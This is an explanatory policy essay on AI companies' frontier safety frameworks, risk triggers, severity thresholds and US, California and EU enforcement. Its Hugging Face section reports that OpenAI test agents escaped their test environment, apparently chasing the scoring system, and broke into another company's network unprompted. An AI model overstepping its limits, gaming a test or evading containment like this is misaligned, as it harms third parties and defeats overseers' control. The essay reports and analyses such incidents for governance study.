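If rules rely on tests, dangers that are hard to test may not get a trigger at all. *Orphan risks at the frontier of artificial intelligence*, a July 2026 preprint by Andrew Maynard from Future of Being Human, compares the safety frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta wrote voluntarily with the documents they wrote to comply with the law, covering 2023 to 2026. Maynard argues that a danger tends to stay in a company's voluntary framework if it does well on four filters: measurability, severity, auditability and competitive cost. He calls dangers that fail these filters "orphan risks". The filters are his interpretation, and he rewrote the paper from a draft by an Anthropic model, but the changes to the frameworks are on the public record.

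His main example is persuasion. OpenAI's first framework, in December 2023, tracked four categories: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, autonomy, and the use of models to change people's beliefs. Persuasion had its own scale from low to critical, like the others. In April 2025, OpenAI removed it, saying these risks did not fit a framework for preventing specified severe harms. By then, OpenAI counted a harm as severe only if it killed or gravely injured thousands of people or caused hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It planned to deal with persuasion through its usage policies and misuse investigations, which had no published thresholds.

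Difficulty of testing does not explain this decision well, because researchers can measure persuasion quite directly by comparing what people believe, or how much they donate, before and after talking to a model. In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Few results on biological uplift are as clear.

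Persuasion seems to have failed Maynard's severity filter instead. OpenAI could fairly say that winning a debate is a long way from killing thousands of people, and that the June 2026 results do not change this. But the biological tests also stop well short of a mass-casualty attack, and biological weapons stayed on the list. Experts can describe a path from a biology test to mass death, whereas persuasion does harm through elections, fraud or extremism, where the damage is spread out and hard to attribute. In Anterola and colleagues' cyber calculation, most of the extra harm came from common crimes such as phishing, which depend on persuading people. A severity floor excludes this kind of harm, however large the total.

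In May 2026, OpenAI brought the subject back as "harmful manipulation" in a separate document, its Frontier Governance Framework. OpenAI described its work on the category as exploratory. Maynard sees little evidence that the danger suddenly increased, and attributes the change to new legal requirements in California and the EU. The European rules are the likelier cause, because California's definition of catastrophic risk does not mention manipulation.

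Anthropic's treatment of cyberattacks shows that a danger can lack a trigger even when the tests for it are excellent. Version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy acknowledged that models able to automate sophisticated attacks could pose serious risks, but left both the threshold and the safeguards undecided. Version 3.0, in February 2026, dropped the category without settling either. Two months later, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a cyberattack test. Anterola and colleagues point out that this triggered no requirement in Anthropic's policy, whereas OpenAI, which had a cyber trigger, added safeguards for GPT-5.5, a model that completed the test less often. Anthropic still tests for cyber skills and can add safeguards voluntarily.

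Testability alone doesn't explain which dangers get a trigger. Anthropic had no trigger for cyberattacks, which have the best tests. All three leading companies have one for biological weapons, even though the tests for them are poor. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its list, although it can be tested. Severity and a company's own judgement about what it can commit to seem to matter at least as much as testability. Either way, the rules lose a similar amount of coherence, because a company that writes its own list can remove a danger without showing that the danger has become smaller.

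The frameworks also do little to find dangers that nobody has listed yet. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Most companies scored close to zero on commitments to identify previously unknown risks. The scores cover only written commitments, so a company may do more than its score suggests. For example, the Frontier Model Forum reports that some developers look for new dangers by studying how people use released models or by consulting experts from outside the usual domains.

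### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, during a test of their cyber skills, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, without being told to. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), a report by the consultancy Booz Allen, describes how the agents escaped the test environment and then used newly discovered weaknesses to break into another company's live network. METR, which investigated, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. The agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test's scoring system worked.

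The incident combined two domains. Cyber tests measure whether a model can break into a system when told to, and loss-of-control tests measure whether it breaks rules unprompted. An unprompted break-in requires both the skill and the tendency. A model that would ignore its limits in 1% of cases is a minor nuisance unless it can get out of its test environment, which would make it a serious danger. Better cyber skills therefore raise the risk of loss of control even if the model's tendency to misbehave stays the same, and a team that looks only at its own domain's trigger could miss this.

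The safeguards that usually follow from a cyber trigger would not have helped much either. Filters on dangerous requests and limits on who may use a model protect against misuse by customers, but these agents were still in OpenAI's own testing. The danger arose during the kind of test a company uses to determine whether a trigger applies.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published that August, described two separate warning signs, the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that Astra, then unreleased, might reach the company's highest cyber threshold. The company then began rewriting its framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the extra computing needed for OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%.

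By November, OpenAI's precautions were less tied to single domains. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes safety reviews before a model moves from research to employee use and again before release. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access and monitors them in most settings. These measures apply whether the worry is hacking, loss of control or both, so they cover combinations better than a list of domain safeguards. They govern the conditions under which a model runs, and OpenAI can apply them without estimating any probability.

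### Would a single number catch more?

Defenders of separate triggers can reply that a single number would have missed these dangers too. This is true if analysts calculate that number by adding up scenarios, because if they leave persuasion off the list, the total won't include it either.

A cap on the total might make the problem worse. A company close to the cap could get below it by deciding to leave a danger out of the calculation. Under separate triggers, dropping a category frees the company from one set of duties, but it doesn't allow more risk in the other categories.

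Still, anyone who calculates a total has to write down a figure for the dangers not on the list, even if it is zero, and other people can then challenge it. Separate triggers don't require such a figure. Forecasters who estimate the chance of catastrophe from any cause do include dangers they can't name, but their estimates have the least evidence behind them. A total therefore helps by showing that something was left out, but it does little to measure what that was.

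Jackson and colleagues describe a better way to find unlisted dangers. Their method starts from a system's capabilities, knowledge, access to tools and possible areas of impact, whereas the usual approach starts from a list of familiar scenarios. Analysts examine how each of these could lead to harm, alone or in combination, and also work backwards from the harm. Such a search might have identified the combination of hacking skill and a tendency to ignore limits before July 2026, but it could also have missed it.

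Companies could also improve by copying one another. A company that adopted the best practice Stelling and colleagues found in the industry for identifying risks would score 47% on that part of their assessment, compared with a median of 16%. The return of manipulation to OpenAI's documents suggests that a list written by regulators can lead a company to cover a danger it had dropped, without anyone having to estimate the total risk.

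## Should each domain's experts own its threshold?

A company that writes its own list of dangers also decides how strict each trigger is. Defenders of separate triggers would give that decision to specialists in each danger. Specialists are best placed to judge how dangerous a model's abilities are, but it's less clear that they should decide how much danger the public has to accept. Experience outside AI also suggests that bodies set very uneven limits when each decides alone.

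### What specialists know

Judging what a model adds to a danger requires knowing what attackers can do without it, and some of that knowledge is secret. American law classifies information about nuclear weapon design, so most employees of an AI company can't tell which of a model's answers on the subject would help a weapons programme. Anthropic has therefore worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the federal agency that maintains American warheads. In 2025 Anthropic announced that they had built a filter to separate harmless nuclear questions from worrying ones. Intelligence agencies may also know which groups have tried to obtain a pathogen and what stopped them.

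Several members of Congress make this argument. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, said in November 2026 that outside testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, wants the national laboratories and experts in cybersecurity, biodefence and nuclear security to lead testing, according to the committee's *Cantwell Says It’s Essential for Federal Agencies to Lead Testing*.

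In *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch* (April 2026), Dean Ball, who helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, doubted that one licensing body modelled on the Food and Drug Administration could cover all the risks of a general-purpose technology. He also feared that industry and anti-AI groups would pressure it, and that it would hold too much power. He would have the government's AI testing centre and other agencies run specialised tests for national security risks, while private groups such as METR check companies' safety claims.

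Ball's point about scope is weaker than his point about power. The FDA itself regulates drugs, vaccines and medical devices through separate centres with their own scientists, so one body can have several kinds of expertise. Britain's AISI already tests models for both hacking and loss of control. Ball's alternative also has specialists test models, which is a smaller role than setting the limits.

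### Who sets the thresholds now

In the United States, companies set the thresholds, even though experts surveyed by Schuett and colleagues firmly rejected letting companies do so alone. In *Toward a Federal Framework*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, compared state bills with European rules and company practice up to June 2026. It found that the strictest state bills failed, while those that mirrored industry practice became law.

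The federal government's official role depends on voluntary cooperation. President Trump's June 2 executive order told agencies to design a scheme in which developers could give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before sharing it with other partners. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* describes the order as built around cybersecurity. The order does not authorise mandatory licensing.

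In practice, the government has gone further. That same month, the administration effectively restricted Anthropic's most capable models and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6, according to *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that wants binding federal standards. In its August blueprint, ARI (2026) wrote that the administration was regularly preventing releases "based on unspecified criteria". If that is right, federal officials were deciding which models were too dangerous without publishing a threshold in any domain, and outsiders could not tell whether specialists had chosen the criteria.

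### What the American proposals would change

None of the main proposals of 2026 would let each domain's experts set that domain's threshold. Most would put one body in charge of every domain and use specialists as testers or advisers. The table compares five of these proposals, based on accounts from MeriTalk, Rep. Trahan's office (2026), Bloomberg's *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers* and TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*.

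| Proposal | Who would set or apply the limits | Dangers named |
|---|---|---|
| Senator Cantwell's framework (October) | The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes standards; government and independent experts test models | Cyberattack, chemical and biological threats, loss of control, agents that escape a test environment |
| American AI Security Act (November), from Gottheimer and Representative Mike Lawler | The Commerce Department writes rules; the National Security Agency (NSA) reviews each model | Cyberattack; chemical, biological and radiological weapons |
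| FRONTIER Act (July), from Representative Lori Trahan | A new Under Secretary of Commerce sets minimum requirements for companies' frameworks | Catastrophic risks, with loss of control as a reportable incident |
| Anthropic's draft bill (late 2026) | Independent evaluators review models; the government can block a release | Biological weapons, cyberattack, loss of control |
| Standards body proposed by Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind (summer) | An industry-funded body with a mostly independent board, under government oversight | Cyberattack, biological threats, deceptive or agentic behaviour |

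Cantwell's proposal could give NIST, which writes technical standards for many industries, the most influence over where the thresholds are set. NIST's guidance is usually voluntary. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, points out that the proposal's introduction says companies should not release a model until an independent audit confirms that it meets the standards, but the later section on audits does not repeat this condition. If the audit is a condition of release, NIST's standards become the thresholds. That requirement would be a big change from the bill Cantwell and Republican Senator Todd Young reintroduced in February. According to *Young, Cantwell Reintroduce Future of AI Innovation Act* (2026), from Young's office, that bill would have NIST's AI centre promote voluntary standards and set up testbeds with the national laboratories.

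The American AI Security Act makes the most use of secret knowledge, because a company would generally have to follow the NSA's recommendations before it could release a model. But the NSA specialises in intercepting communications and in cybersecurity, so it would have to borrow chemists from elsewhere to judge a model's help with a nerve agent. Anthropic's bill would leave the final decision to someone who specialises in none of the dangers. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* reports that the Commerce Department would have to take its evidence to a federal judge, who would decide whether to halt the release.

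Other proposals centralise further. Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued in June for a federal agency like the one that regulates aviation, with power to block unsafe models. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* reports that Senator Sanders would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence and permanently ban AI that exceeds the human brain in most functions, so legislators would set that limit themselves. In September a coalition of advocacy groups asked the Senate to let the government, not companies, set binding standards, but its letter, published by ARI (2026), didn't name an agency.

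Congress is having the same argument about its own committees. Democrats take control in January 2027, and Senator John Hickenlooper wants a select committee to bring AI issues together. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, said that taking AI away from the existing committees "makes no sense", according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*. Any law would need President Trump's signature, and AP reports that he has bristled at anything that could hinder the industry.

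### Loss of control has no established experts

American agencies have followed nuclear weapons and hacking for decades. No agency has comparable experience with AI systems that escape control, because until recently there were hardly any cases to study.

NIST, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) began to fill the gap on October 16, 2026, when they published ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test AI agents. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the agencies define a control incident as one or more agents taking significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's limits on the task or human oversight. The AI system itself causes a control incident, whereas an ordinary security incident involves someone attacking a computer system. If an agent obeys malicious instructions that an attacker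 has planted, the agencies count its actions as instructed and do not treat them as the primary cause of a control incident.

Investigators may therefore have to find out why an agent acted before they know whose case it is. The agencies also built the practices on existing cybersecurity guidance. Cybersecurity specialists know a lot about containment and tracing network activity, but they have no special insight into why a model departs from its instructions. The definition also classifies events after they happen and doesn't specify which abilities or tendencies should stop a model from being released.

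NIST is trying to create a group of experts. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that more than 400 people attended NIST's workshop on AI incidents, and that the agency plans a task group on what agents can do and how to monitor and contain them. The Irish Times' *'You should freak out'* (2026) reports that the European Commission has hired outside specialists, including METR, to help its regulators spot signs that models are evading oversight. METR has also worked with OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon. Such ties are hard to avoid when companies control access to the most capable models.

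Experts on loss of control also disagree about the worst case. The second International AI Safety Report, guided by 100 experts, found that some experts consider human extinction plausible and others do not. When views are this divided, the choice of experts largely determines the threshold. Biosecurity specialists disagree too, but more about probabilities and methods than about whether a mass-casualty attack is possible.

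### How dangerous, and how much danger to accept

Suppose biologists estimate that releasing a model would raise the yearly chance of an attack that kills 10,000 people from 0.10% to 0.12%, which adds two expected deaths a year. Suppose the model would also help researchers find medicines that save 100 people a year. The biologists are the right people to estimate the risk of an attack. But whether to accept a small chance of mass death in return for a steady benefit depends on values, and on whether the people at risk are the people who would gain. Biologists have no more authority over that decision than anyone else.

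Experts often answer both questions together. Beth Barnes, who heads METR, said on a podcast in 2025 that she would expect the world in general to agree that the benefits of having AI sooner are not worth "whole number percentage risks" of destroying civilisation. She may well be right, but that is a prediction about public opinion, which METR's tests of models don't measure.

In practice, it is hard to separate how much a model helps from how much help is too much, because specialists judge both when they decide that its help is "significant". They also have to weigh missing some dangerous models against restricting some harmless ones. If a biosecurity agency sets the limit, the public will blame it for an attack it failed to prevent, but few people will notice a medicine that arrives late. A company's own biologists may face the opposite pressure, since delays cost their employer money.

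Legislators could answer the second question by setting a limit on risk, and specialists could derive the capability thresholds from it, much as in Koessler and colleagues' procedure. Nobody has the estimates this requires for biological weapons, so specialists there could instead describe what a model at each level of capability would let a novice do, and elected officials could choose a level. The officials still wouldn't know how many deaths to expect at that level, but they would have to answer to voters for the choice.

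### The cost of a life-year, by agency

When each domain sets its own limit, some limits end up stricter than others. The best-known evidence comes from American safety regulation. Tengs and colleagues (1995), in *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Cost-Effectiveness*, collected published economic analyses of 587 measures, from vaccinations to controls on factory emissions. For each, they calculated the net cost of saving one life-year, meaning one extra year of life for one person, and adjusted the published figures where they could to make the methods comparable.

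Some measures saved more money than they cost. The most expensive cost $99 billion per life-year. The median was $42,000 overall, $19,000 for medical measures, $48,000 for preventing injuries and $2.8 million for controlling toxic substances. The medians for the regulations of five federal agencies, in 1993 dollars, were:

| Agency | Median cost per life-year saved |
|---|---|
| Federal Aviation Administration | $23,000 |
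| Consumer Product Safety Commission | $68,000 |
| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration | $78,000 |
| Occupational Safety and Health Administration | $88,000 |
| Environmental Protection Agency | $7.6 million |

The highest median is about 330 times the lowest, but almost all of that difference comes from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The first four agencies are within a factor of four of one another. Separate agencies don't always end up far apart, but they can, and nothing in the system corrected the EPA's difference from the others.

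Tengs and Graham (1996), in *The Opportunity Costs of Haphazard Social Investments in Life-Saving*, estimated the effect of this unevenness using 185 measures for which they had national figures. The United States was spending $21.4 billion a year on these measures and preventing about 56,700 early deaths. Spending the same money on the most cost-effective measures first would have prevented about 60,200 more, roughly doubling the total.

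There are good reasons not to take these figures at face value:

- **Selection.** The measures were the ones that economists had chosen to analyse, and they included regulations that agencies had only proposed. In *The Humbugs of the Anti-Regulatory Movement* (2002), Heinzerling and Ackerman objected that many of the expensive environmental measures had never taken effect, so abandoning them would free no money.
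- **Discounting.** Tengs and colleagues reduced the value of future life-years by 5% for each year of delay. A life-year saved 20 years from now counts for less than two-fifths of one saved today. This makes rules against pollution look expensive, because cancers often take decades to develop.
- **Missing benefits.** The studies counted only lives saved. Environmental rules also prevent illnesses that don't kill, and they protect rivers and wildlife.
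- **Other causes.** Costs also varied enormously among measures of the same kind, so the 60,200 deaths are not all the result of dividing the work between agencies. Some of the difference between agencies was Congress's doing. The Supreme Court confirmed in 2001 that the EPA may not consider costs when it sets national air quality standards.

The last point matters most for AI. If the EPA's specialists were strict because Congress told them to be, the unevenness came from a political decision about how much risk to accept. Putting different experts in charge of the thresholds would not have removed that unevenness, but a common instruction from Congress might have.

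The studies apply only partly to AI. They relied on records of deaths and costs that don't exist for biological attacks with AI or for loss of control. They also describe harms that mostly recur every year, whereas AI rules target rare disasters, and a society may be willing to pay more to avoid 10,000 deaths at once than 10,000 separate ones. The remedy would be easier for AI, though, because a developer pays for all its safeguards from one budget, while a factory's spending on emissions controls can't be moved into hospital budgets.

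### Judging one kind of case at a time

Agencies' thresholds could also diverge without any instruction from a legislature, because each agency looks at its own cases. Sunstein, Kahneman, Schkade and Ritov (2002), in *Predictably Incoherent Judgments*, argue that people judging a case by itself compare it with others of the same kind, and that their judgement can change when they see a case of a different kind beside it.

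They tested this with punitive damages, the extra sums American juries can award to punish a defendant. In an example Kahneman retells in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), one case involves a child who was burned because a company's pyjamas were not fire-resistant enough. In the other, a bank lost $10 million through another bank's dishonest dealings. Half of the mock jurors saw the child's case first and half saw the bank's, and then everyone considered both together. Jurors awarded more to the bank than to the child when they had seen only one case, but raised the child's award above the bank's when they saw both.

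Sunstein and colleagues found a similar pattern in federal penalties. The maximum fine for a serious breach of worker safety rules was $7,000, while a breach of the Wild Bird Conservation Act could cost $25,000. Each figure looks reasonable beside other penalties in its field, but the two look odd together. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment, because Congress passed the laws at different times and for different reasons.

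AI thresholds could go wrong in the same way. A pandemic specialist, who works with scenarios of millions of deaths, might regard an attack that kills 100 people as small, while a cybersecurity specialist, whose cases rarely kill anyone, might regard it as extraordinary. If each set a trigger for "severe" harm, the cyber trigger would require far fewer deaths, even though neither specialist had made a mistake by the standards of their field.

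The experiment is limited evidence about regulators because the jurors were ordinary people deciding invented cases, with no expertise and no responsibility for the result. Specialists with data might judge more consistently. The second judgement is also not necessarily better than the first. Kahneman generally prefers the broader view, but he warns against trusting a comparison chosen by someone with an interest in the outcome. For example, an AI company that wanted a looser biological trigger could ask officials to compare the biological risk with the deaths that cars or tobacco cause every year.

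### Would a shared severity scale help?

A shared severity scale would grade outcomes in every domain by the same units, such as deaths and dollars of damage. The severity floor in American law is a start on such a scale, and Anthropic's draft bill would apply that floor to biological weapons, cyberattack and loss of control alike. The floor is set at 50 people or $1 billion, which implies an exchange rate of $20 million per person, whether or not the legislators intended one. A fuller scale would add steps above the floor, perhaps at 1,000 and 100,000 deaths, and specialists would place each scenario on it.

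The units in which experts rate danger matter. In an earlier experiment, *Shared Outrage and Erratic Awards* (1998), Kahneman, Schkade and Sunstein asked 899 people eligible for jury service in Texas to judge personal injury cases. They largely agreed when they rated on a short scale how severely to punish a company, but their dollar awards varied widely. Specialists rating dangers from "low" to "critical" might agree just as well within their own domain. But "critical" could still mean something different in biology than in cybersecurity, and the agreement within each group would hide this. A scale in deaths and dollars avoids that problem, though people will find it harder to agree on the figures.

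Specialists from each domain could also grade one another's scenarios. If the cybersecurity group had to rate a pandemic and a power cut on the same scale, it would see how its own trigger compared with the others before anyone adopted it. None of this requires a probability, so the objection that nobody can estimate the total risk doesn't apply. The process would need someone whose job covers every domain, a role NIST would have under Cantwell's framework and the new Under Secretary might have under the FRONTIER Act.

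A severity scale still leaves out probability. If a biological trigger allows a 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of an attack that kills 1,000 people and a cyber trigger allows a 1-in-100 yearly chance of an equally deadly attack, the two look identical on the scale. Rough bands of probability, such as "between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 a year", would show this hundredfold difference even if each estimate were wrong by a factor of three. Specialists could probably supply the bands for cyberattack now. For loss of control, they could not agree on probability or severity, since some would place it at the very top of the severity scale and others far lower.

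## Can regulators read and enforce separate triggers more easily?

A regulator can enforce even a well-set threshold only if it can find out when a model has crossed it. Defenders of separate triggers claim this is easier for a trigger in one domain than for a limit on total risk. Their claim holds only if an outsider with reasonable access can tell whether a model has crossed the line, and if crossing it has consequences the company can't simply waive. Some cyber triggers nearly meet the first condition. Very few triggers in any domain meet the second, and governments that want firmer powers have often turned to rules that cut across domains.

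### What an outsider would have to show

Anterola and colleagues compare the leading companies' cyber triggers. OpenAI has two levels, High and Critical, and Google DeepMind has one. The wording below is from 2025.

| Trigger | Condition (shortened) | What an outsider would have to show |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI High | Removes bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, including by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets" or the discovery and use of relevant flaws | The model completes such attacks, and the targets were hardened enough |
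| OpenAI Critical | Without human help, finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a broad goal | The same, on harder and more varied targets |
| Google DeepMind | Gives "sufficient uplift" with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale | How much harm attackers would do with and without the model |

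A model that can find and exploit flaws in ordinary company software by itself reaches OpenAI's High level. Google DeepMind's trigger also requires an estimate of how much extra damage attackers would cause with the model. If that estimate is $200 million a year and the company thinks "severe" damage begins at $1 billion, the model doesn't meet the trigger. Two companies could therefore release equally capable models, one with extra safeguards and one without, and both would be following their own rules.

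Google DeepMind's wording has the advantage of comparing the model with a fixed baseline, a world "without generative AI", whereas OpenAI's wording doesn't name a comparison. But fewer attackers work without AI each year, so the baseline gets harder to observe.

OpenAI's wording is easier to test, although evaluators can still disagree, as with GPT-6 Astra, about whether a target counts as "hardened".

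xAI's 2025 framework used numbers instead. According to a comparison by the Future of Life Institute, a model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and to be dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK. These are the most readable triggers in the industry, but xAI didn't link them to any scenario of harm or to any particular safeguard. The biology limit also measures how often a model refuses, which shows how well a safeguard works and not what the model knows. And the biology questions are internal, so outsiders can't run that test.

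Companies sometimes have a good reason to keep a trigger vague, because a precise public list of dangerous abilities would tell attackers what to ask for. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic acknowledged that it was "uncertain how to choose a specific threshold" for weapons. It shared its list of the specific abilities that worried it only with selected organisations, such as the AI Safety Institute. Meta also withheld the details of its threat scenarios. In the weapons domains, government testers with access to secrets are therefore best able to read a trigger, and the public has to trust them.

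### When a trigger led to action

GPT-6 Astra is the clearest case of a trigger changing what a company did. In August 2026, OpenAI judged that the model might reach the Critical level. It paused a significant number of Astra-related and cyber research workloads until they could meet a tougher security standard, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. On September 1, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model at that level and would need stronger safeguards. Axios reported that month that only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber abilities.

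Customers, rivals and officials could all see which line the model had crossed and roughly what changed because of it. If only an estimate of total risk had risen, OpenAI's staff would not have known which safeguards to add. The trigger also worked early, because a possible crossing was enough to stop some work.

However, OpenAI wrote the trigger, judged whether Astra met it, and decided what should follow. The Future of Life Institute's comparison lists a halt to development among the consequences of reaching Critical under the 2025 framework. OpenAI paused part of its work, but it also began to rewrite the framework because its models were approaching or crossing the thresholds. The rewrite may be sensible, since much of the framework dates from 2023. But a company's promise is much weaker if the company can change the consequences when it reaches a threshold.

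### When a company rewrote the trigger

Anthropic revised its policy in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The revision also removed the unfinished cyber category. To know what happens after a model crosses a threshold, an outsider now also has to judge how far ahead Anthropic is, and most of the evidence for that is inside the companies.

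In a September 2026 system card (the safety report a developer publishes with a model), Anthropic reported that the model had reached one of the company's weapons thresholds but not the next, so a reader can tell which safeguards should apply. Anthropic also rated the risk from misalignment, meaning a model that pursues aims its developer didn't intend, as "low", but a reader can't tell what result would have changed the rating to "moderate". Regulators can't enforce a verbal judgement like this, though it may be more honest than a numerical limit because a clean test record proves little about loss of control.

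Such changes were happening before 2026. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments over time without clear justification. They argue that outsiders can't easily tell weakening from reasonable adaptation without a log of the changes and the reasons for them. Written commitments at least make changes visible. Anthropic's change made news because its earlier policy contained an explicit pledge.

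Stelling and colleagues also found that companies keep discretion over what they do when they reach a trigger. Most of the 12 frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development, and they don't make clear who makes the final decision. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on involving internal auditors, and all 12 scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Most of the companies have a threshold of some kind, but an outsider often can't predict what they would do on reaching it.

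### Enforcement in California and Illinois

Under California's SB 53, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that fails to publish required documents, makes materially false statements about its compliance, or fails to report incidents (National Law Review, *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks*, 2026). Private citizens cannot sue over these duties. Developers can also face fines for breaking their own frameworks, but Stelling and colleagues note that the law does not make clear what counts as a violation.

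An earlier version of the bill would have let the attorney general write rules, which could have settled the question. The final version instead has the Department of Technology make recommendations to the legislature, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. If a company's trigger depends on "meaningful" uplift and the company decides its model's uplift isn't meaningful, the attorney general would have to persuade a judge otherwise.

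The law also sets a high trigger for reporting incidents. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes it as covering only deaths, injuries or the "materialization of a catastrophic risk". The National Law Review's summary adds cases in which a model deceives its developer to subvert safety controls, even if nobody is injured. Nobody appears to have died or been hurt when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so any duty to report the incident might depend on whether their escape counts as deception. Governor Newsom's order of September 2026 asked agencies how to extend reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents".

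California's biggest enforcement action so far doesn't depend on a capability threshold. On November 16, 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, the first such suit by a state, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. Bonta alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies, misled the public about how securely it tested its models, and admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has ruled on these claims. In August, a coalition of other attorneys general had written to OpenAI that it might have violated consumer-protection and data-privacy statutes, City & State PA (2026) reported.

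Penalties under older laws can be much smaller. Bonta is seeking $2,500 per violation, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the penalty would be $200,000, compared with a maximum of $80 million at SB 53's rate. Courts can count violations in other ways, and the suit also asks for an order requiring safer testing, which may matter more to OpenAI than the money.

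The case offers some support for concrete commitments. An escape is strong evidence against a company that told the public its test environment was secure. If the company had instead promised to keep the yearly chance of catastrophe below 1 in 10,000, almost no single event could prove the promise false. But the promise in this case was about safeguards, and a company can make that kind of promise without any domain trigger.

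*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on SB 53's first year, describes the law as a bargain in which companies design their own precautions, because they hold most of the technical knowledge, and public bodies gain the means to check them. The report recommends that California strengthen independent evaluation and make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. It also says California still has to decide how detailed company frameworks should be. That decision largely determines whether outsiders can understand a trigger. Some contributors to the report have since joined organisations that the law affects, including Anthropic and the state office that receives incident reports.

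John Bailey defends the same approach in the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). He considers mandatory transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. That is a reasonable argument for letting companies write their own triggers, but doing so gives up some of the supposed advantage in enforcement, since a trigger is harder to enforce when the company can revise it every year.

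The yearly audits that Illinois will require from 2028 have a similar limit. An auditor can check that a company ran the tests it promised, recorded a decision and added the safeguards its framework requires. But if the framework asks whether uplift is "significant", the auditor can confirm that someone answered, while the law gives no standard for deciding whether the answer was right.

Auditors also depend on the companies they audit. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies, CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports. The recommendations Newsom released in November would have the state license auditors and consider assigning them to companies. They would also cut the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours. The legislature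 would have to pass all of these changes.

### The European Commission's powers

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, request changes, and restrict or withdraw a model from the European market. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

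The Commission can ask for measures to reduce a systemic risk if its own evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern" about that risk, even if the model hasn't crossed the company's own trigger. The concern can relate to one or more domains. The Code of Practice also calls for "clear and measurable thresholds" from signatories, so a vague trigger gives the Commission a basis for doubting that a signatory is following the Code, which California's attorney general lacks. The European system uses separate thresholds for routine work and a general judgement about risk when the regulator steps in.

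### Two rules that ignore domains

The clearest number in AI law is the compute threshold, which doesn't depend on the kind of danger. The three state laws cover any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, whether the concern is that it will help make pathogens or hack banks.

Even this number is hard for the public to check. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) had to rely on outside analysts' estimates of which models exceeded California's threshold, and these suggested that only a few did. DeepSeek's latest models at the time fell below the threshold, although US government testing indicated that they were far more vulnerable to hijacking and jailbreaking (tricks that get a model past its safeguards) than similar American models.

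Better training methods also weaken the threshold over time. If the computing needed for a given level of ability halved every year, a model that took 10^26 operations in one year would take about 1.25 × 10^25 three years later, an eighth of the legal threshold. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must report each year on whether the definitions still fit. The threshold is easy to apply largely because it measures computing rather than risk. When Newsom vetoed the stricter 2024 bill, he objected that size is a poor guide to danger, and the experts he then consulted agreed that other factors should count (Jackson, 2025, *California Needs AI Law to Protect from ‘Irreversible Harms’*).

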